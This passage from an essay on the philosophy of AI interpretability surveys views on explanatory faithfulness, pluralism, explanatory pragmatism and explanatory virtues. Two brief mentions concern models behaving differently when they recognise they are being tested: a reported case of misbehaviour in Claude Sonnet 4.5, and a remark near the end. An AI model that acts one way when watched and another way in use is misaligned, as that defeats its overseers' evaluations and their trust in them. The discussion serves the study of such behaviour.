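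Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning twice. First, neural networks also succeed on new data, so their internal representations probably correspond to real structure in the world. Second, if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions on those activations have the effects it implies, it would be a strange coincidence if the explanation didn't at least approximately match the network's own. They call such a match explanatory faithfulness, as distinct from behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation and the network produce the same outputs.

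This is a good reason to think a successful explanation is roughly right, but it doesn't show that only one explanation could succeed. In the XOR network, 159 mappings between a formula and the neurons passed every test, so it wasn't surprising that any one of them passed.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that those tests were too lenient. Many of the XOR explanations treated each neuron as either on or off. Far fewer explanations would pass if they had to match the activations themselves. But the explanation that matches them best is a complete record of the network's arithmetic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and say that it is always available but typically not good, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Anyone who wants a shorter explanation must decide how much precision to give up.

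They accept this consequence. They quote a maxim by the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that someone must also choose how to measure precision. In their view, the best explanation depends on what concepts the interpreter already has and what they want to do. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, but a safety guarantee needs a much more exact one.

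So even if a model had a unique ur-explanation, its interpretability wouldn't depend on the model alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also consider "alien concepts", which a model relies on but no human could grasp. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that people can understand everything important in such a model or, in a weaker version, most of it. They offer the principle as a conjecture and leave the arguments for later work. If it is false, a model could have a single true explanation that no person will understand.

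### Several decompositions for several aims

Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is *the* mechanism of life. A neuroscientist can treat the firing of a brain cell as a basic event in one study and explain it by the opening of ion channels in another. Which level matters most depends largely on the researcher's goal.

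Williams and colleagues apply this to feature splitting in sparse autoencoders. Splitting, which researchers often treat as a defect, is one only if there is a correct number of features. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. They recommend explanatory pluralism, and suggest that it lets researchers tell a real obstacle from a by-product of how they chose to describe the network.

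Pluralism fits learned features well, but it doesn't fit the rival explanations of the XOR network, which all have the same aim. The comparison with biology counts against accepting those rivals together, because descriptions at different levels in biology have to agree. If an account of the ion channels implied that a brain cell couldn't fire, and the cell fired, a biologist would look for the mistake. The rival XOR explanations make claims at the same level, about which artificial neuron holds the value of "A or B".

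Even if there are several valid kinds of explanation, the word "interpretable" may still have only one meaning. People can travel from London to Paris by train, plane or bicycle, for example, and "travel" means the same thing each time.

### One concept with blanks to fill in

If the common element isn't in the network, it may be in the relation between the network and the people who want to understand it. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, takes this approach and evaluates techniques by whether they meet the distinct explanatory requirements of different stakeholders. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, give an explicit definition. In slightly simplified form:

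An explainer S can explain a phenomenon P to an audience A in a conversation C to the extent that S can give A information that lets A draw the inferences about P that the purposes salient in C require.

The definition rests on the idea that explaining is communication whose function is to produce understanding, and that understanding is an ability to draw inferences, not just a stock of facts. A person who has memorised a textbook on computers but can't work out why one has overheated doesn't understand computers. Which inferences matter depends on the purpose. Someone who says "I understand how my fridge works" may mean only that they can keep food fresh in it. When it breaks, the same person may truthfully say that they don't understand it, because the purpose is now to repair it.

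This definition adds the purpose to the four-part form of an interpretability claim. This is an improvement because the purpose determines which measure of degree is relevant. The test is whether interventions have the predicted effects if an engineer wants to repair a model, and how many wrong recommendations a loan officer catches if the officer wants to catch them. The measures in the table differ so much partly because they serve different purposes.

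Nyrup and Robinson discuss a model that researchers trained to predict whether patients with severe brain injuries would regain consciousness within 12 months. It was right 88% of the time on patients from outside the training data. The researchers wrote that it had "good interpretability", which they said would reassure physicians and scientists about the significance of different predictors. Nyrup and Robinson would ask who has to understand the model, what they need to infer, what information would let them infer it, and who can supply that information. An explanation that satisfies a scientist checking the predictors may not satisfy a family deciding about life support. Nyrup and Robinson also describe a hospital project in which clinicians using a program to detect sepsis had little interest in the cause of the sepsis, since the treatment was the same whatever the cause. The clinicians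 wanted to know what data the program used, how its developers had validated it, and which decisions it was meant to support.

"Useful" has one meaning, even though a thing is always useful to someone for some purpose. The definition of interpretability has the same structure, so the objection that it is so broad that almost anything fits it would apply to "useful" as well. A hammer can be useful for driving nails and useless for cutting wood without contradiction, and nobody should expect a single measurement of how useful it is in general. On this comparison, interpretability is one concept, while faithfulness, readability and predictive success are distinct properties that matter to different degrees for different purposes. This seems to fit the cases better than either a single scale or a collection of unrelated meanings.

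A more serious difficulty is that a false account of the process could count as a good explanation if the purpose requires only correct predictions. In Zhou and Danks's example, someone who is wrong about how a program computes x² − y² can still predict every output. In a later version of the framework, *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues, 2026), the quality of an explanation depends on technical properties such as faithfulness as well as on the participants' goals, tools and contexts. This rules out the worst cases, and it also means that an explanation can be bad even if it suits its audience perfectly.

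*Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021), a paper on the philosophy of explainable AI, raises a different problem for Zednik's approach. It accepts that people need certain knowledge but argues that social and normative values matter too, particularly if people are to engage critically with the explanations they receive. A bank might decide that applicants need to know only how to get approved next time, even though some of them want to know whether the refusal was fair. Nyrup and Robinson say their framework makes such disagreements about purposes visible, but this doesn't settle whose purpose should count.

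In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) agree that a system's opacity is relative to a person's interests and knowledge. They object to the research strategy that often follows, in which each audience gets an explanation for its own situation and nobody investigates how the system works as a whole. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests hadn't revealed this, and highlighting the label as the important part of the image wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers found the reason in neurons inside the model that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

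The relational view can accommodate this, because anticipating failures in unfamiliar situations is itself a purpose. But Kästner and Crook are right that a list of today's audiences and their questions won't include questions nobody has thought of yet.

### Explaining first and interpreting afterwards

Some of the confusion may come from using one word for two activities. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks are already explainable by the standards philosophers have long applied to the rest of science. By one such standard, a valid deduction from laws and facts is an explanation. A network's weights, its input and the rules of its arithmetic together imply its output, so they explain it. Replacing one premise with a thousand that imply it makes the deduction harder to follow, but the deduction is still valid. In their view, complexity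 makes a network harder to understand but no less explainable.

They propose that interpretation is something people do to an explanation to produce a more understandable one. The new explanation may cover only one case, approximate the original, or express the same content in more familiar terms. For example, a doctor who can't follow the full calculation behind a scan result might instead receive an explanation of that one patient's classification. Interpretation therefore depends on the audience, because an explanation that an engineer understands may mean nothing to a radiologist.

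This explains how a language model can seem both completely explained and not understood at all. The full record of its arithmetic is an explanation in the sense Erasmus and colleagues use, and circuits, features and written descriptions are attempts to interpret it. Many people would refuse to call billions of multiplications an explanation. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept the record as an explanation and deny only that it is a good one, so their disagreement with Erasmus and colleagues is mostly verbal. Defining interpretation as replacing one explanation with another is also useful in practice, because it prompts people to ask what the replacement lost, which they rarely ask about an explanation that seems clear.

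### Doing without the word

Krishnan takes a more radical position in *Against Interpretability* (2020), arguing that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a proposed technical definition is correct. Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability for some further purpose, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that they mistake this one possible solution for the problem and overlook others. Krishnan would discuss those purposes directly wherever possible.

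The bank loan example supports this. Rerunning the application with a different address gives direct evidence about discrimination, without anyone having to interpret the model or agree on what interpreting means.

Erasmus and colleagues reply that the existence of other solutions is no reason to stop seeking a definition. Nyrup and Robinson add that engineers, doctors, regulators and ethicists need a shared framework to compare their work. Another reply is that some aims are hard to reach by testing behaviour alone. For example, researchers exposed misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by subtracting its internal representation of being tested. They could have described their aim without the word "interpretability", but their method required looking inside the model.

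Krishnan's advice therefore works best as a rule for writing. A sentence such as "regulators should require interpretable models" is usually better if its author replaces "interpretable" with a description of what regulators should be able to do. The word is still useful as the name of a research field, but it is too vague to describe a particular model.

### Different questions and conflicting answers

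Even if explanations depend on methods, that doesn't mean researchers can find whatever they like. A thermometer that reads 20 in Celsius reads 68 in Fahrenheit. The choice of scale is a convention, but once the scale is chosen, the temperature determines the reading.

Many explanations that seem to conflict are compatible because they answer different questions. Nyrup and Robinson give the example of why a cheetah can run at up to 120 km/h. A physiologist cites its muscles, an ecologist cites its fast prey, and a historian of evolution traces the species it descended from. All three can be right. Similarly, a general feature and the narrower features it splits into can both describe a model correctly. It can also be true both that most neurons have one main function and that researchers understand little of how neurons work together.

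We can check whether two claims really conflict by writing out the target, purpose, audience, method and measure of each. If they no longer contradict each other, they were answers to different questions. If they still contradict each other, one may be wrong, and a better experiment can show it. This may be the case with the two graphs for the prompt about Copenhagen. Alternatively, the results of every available test may be consistent with both claims, as with the rival circuits for XOR.

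When several explanations survive the tests, researchers can still report what those explanations have in common. In one XOR network, the tests left only four candidate formulas. Saying that the network uses one of these four is less satisfying than identifying a single formula, but it is true and far from arbitrary.

### A common standard for explanations

Philosophers of science have a longer list of reasons for preferring one theory to another when both fit the data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, turn this list into a standard for interpretability research. They did so partly because *A Toy Model of Universality* and a later study had proposed inconsistent mechanisms for the same algorithmic task, which another group then set out to unify.

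Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the items on their list explanatory virtues, which they define as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Several have familiar names, such as accuracy, simplicity, consistency and falsifiability. Others need some explanation. A fruitful explanation predicts data that nobody had when they proposed it. A unifying one connects observations that would otherwise seem separate. They measure this by comparing the probability of the observations together with the probability they would have if they were unrelated:

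co-explanation = log [P(all observations) / (P(observation 1) × P(observation 2) × …)]

Suppose an explanation gives each of two behaviours a probability of 1/2 but implies that they always occur together. The probability of both is then 1/2, compared with 1/4 if they were independent. The ratio is 2, so the explanation gains log₂ 2 = 1 bit for connecting them.

An explanation is "hard to vary" if no small change to it would improve the balance between accuracy and complexity:

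score = log (accuracy) − complexity

Accuracy here is the probability the explanation assigns to the observed data. If that probability is 1/16 and the explanation takes 10 bits to state, the score is −4 − 10 = −14. Adding a special exception might lengthen the explanation by 3 bits and raise the probability to 1/8. The score would then fall to −3 − 13 = −16, so the exception isn't worth adding.

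Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that current methods fall short of these standards. Circuits do well on falsifiability, but researchers usually study them one at a time, with little attention to how they fit together or to general laws about which circuits a network will contain. Sparse autoencoders may be too easy to vary, because researchers can enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason, and some features hardly affect the model's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guaranteed bound on a model's performance. A better explanation gives a tighter bound with less computation. Yip and colleagues used a similar idea to measure how much their account of modular addition explained, but nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

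The virtues would settle only some disputes. Whether an explanation is hard to vary depends on how it compares with similar explanations, so two very different explanations can both qualify. The virtues can also conflict, since a more accurate explanation is often less simple. And simplicity has at least three measures, which may rank explanations differently: the number of things the explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it.

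The choice of measure matters in practice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that judging sparse autoencoders by description length rather than the number of active features prevented unwanted splitting, gave a principled way to choose the dictionary size and ensured a unique explanation. But the fact that a rule leaves only one explanation is weak evidence that the explanation is true, because choosing the first one alphabetically would also leave only one. The case for description length depends on whether shorter descriptions are more often true of neural networks, and researchers can test this only where they already know the right answer.

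### Behaviour as a check on internal evidence

Another way to choose between rival explanations is to see which one predicts what a model does in new circumstances. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal methods can't answer many of the most important questions without such tests.

Friedman and Duede's main example is belief. Researchers have trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true, and some describe what the probes detect as the model's beliefs. But Friedman and Duede point out that people also act on things they accept without believing. A defence lawyer, for example, may proceed in court as though a client is innocent. Like belief, acceptance guides action and has to be fairly coherent, so a probe thought to detect belief could equally be detecting acceptance. Philosophers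 tell the two apart by changing the circumstances. Belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, while acceptance changes with the practical stakes.

The concepts researchers choose can also affect what a probe finds. In studies of a model trained on Othello, probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers labeled the squares as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". A probe for truth might likewise be detecting what most experts believe instead, which would match the labels on most test sentences.

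Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience. Someone who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would be unlikely to discover that flight exists. Biologists first saw birds fly and could then ask what feathers contribute to flight. For language models, Friedman and Duede propose systematically varying the conversation, including the model's training and instructions, the prompts, the tools available and how much of the earlier conversation the model can use.

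They don't reject internal methods. Williams and colleagues defend research on mechanisms but reach a compatible view, calling the contrast between mechanistic and behavioural approaches misleading. Researchers need behaviour to decide what to explain, and a model's characteristic errors can reveal which algorithm it uses. The Pizza algorithm, for example, has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

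Behaviour alone also fails to rule out rival explanations, because different processes can give identical outputs and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Each kind of evidence is most useful where the other is weak. Two explanations of a language model's workings may make the same predictions for every prompt in a study but different predictions for the next one, which researchers can then run to test them.
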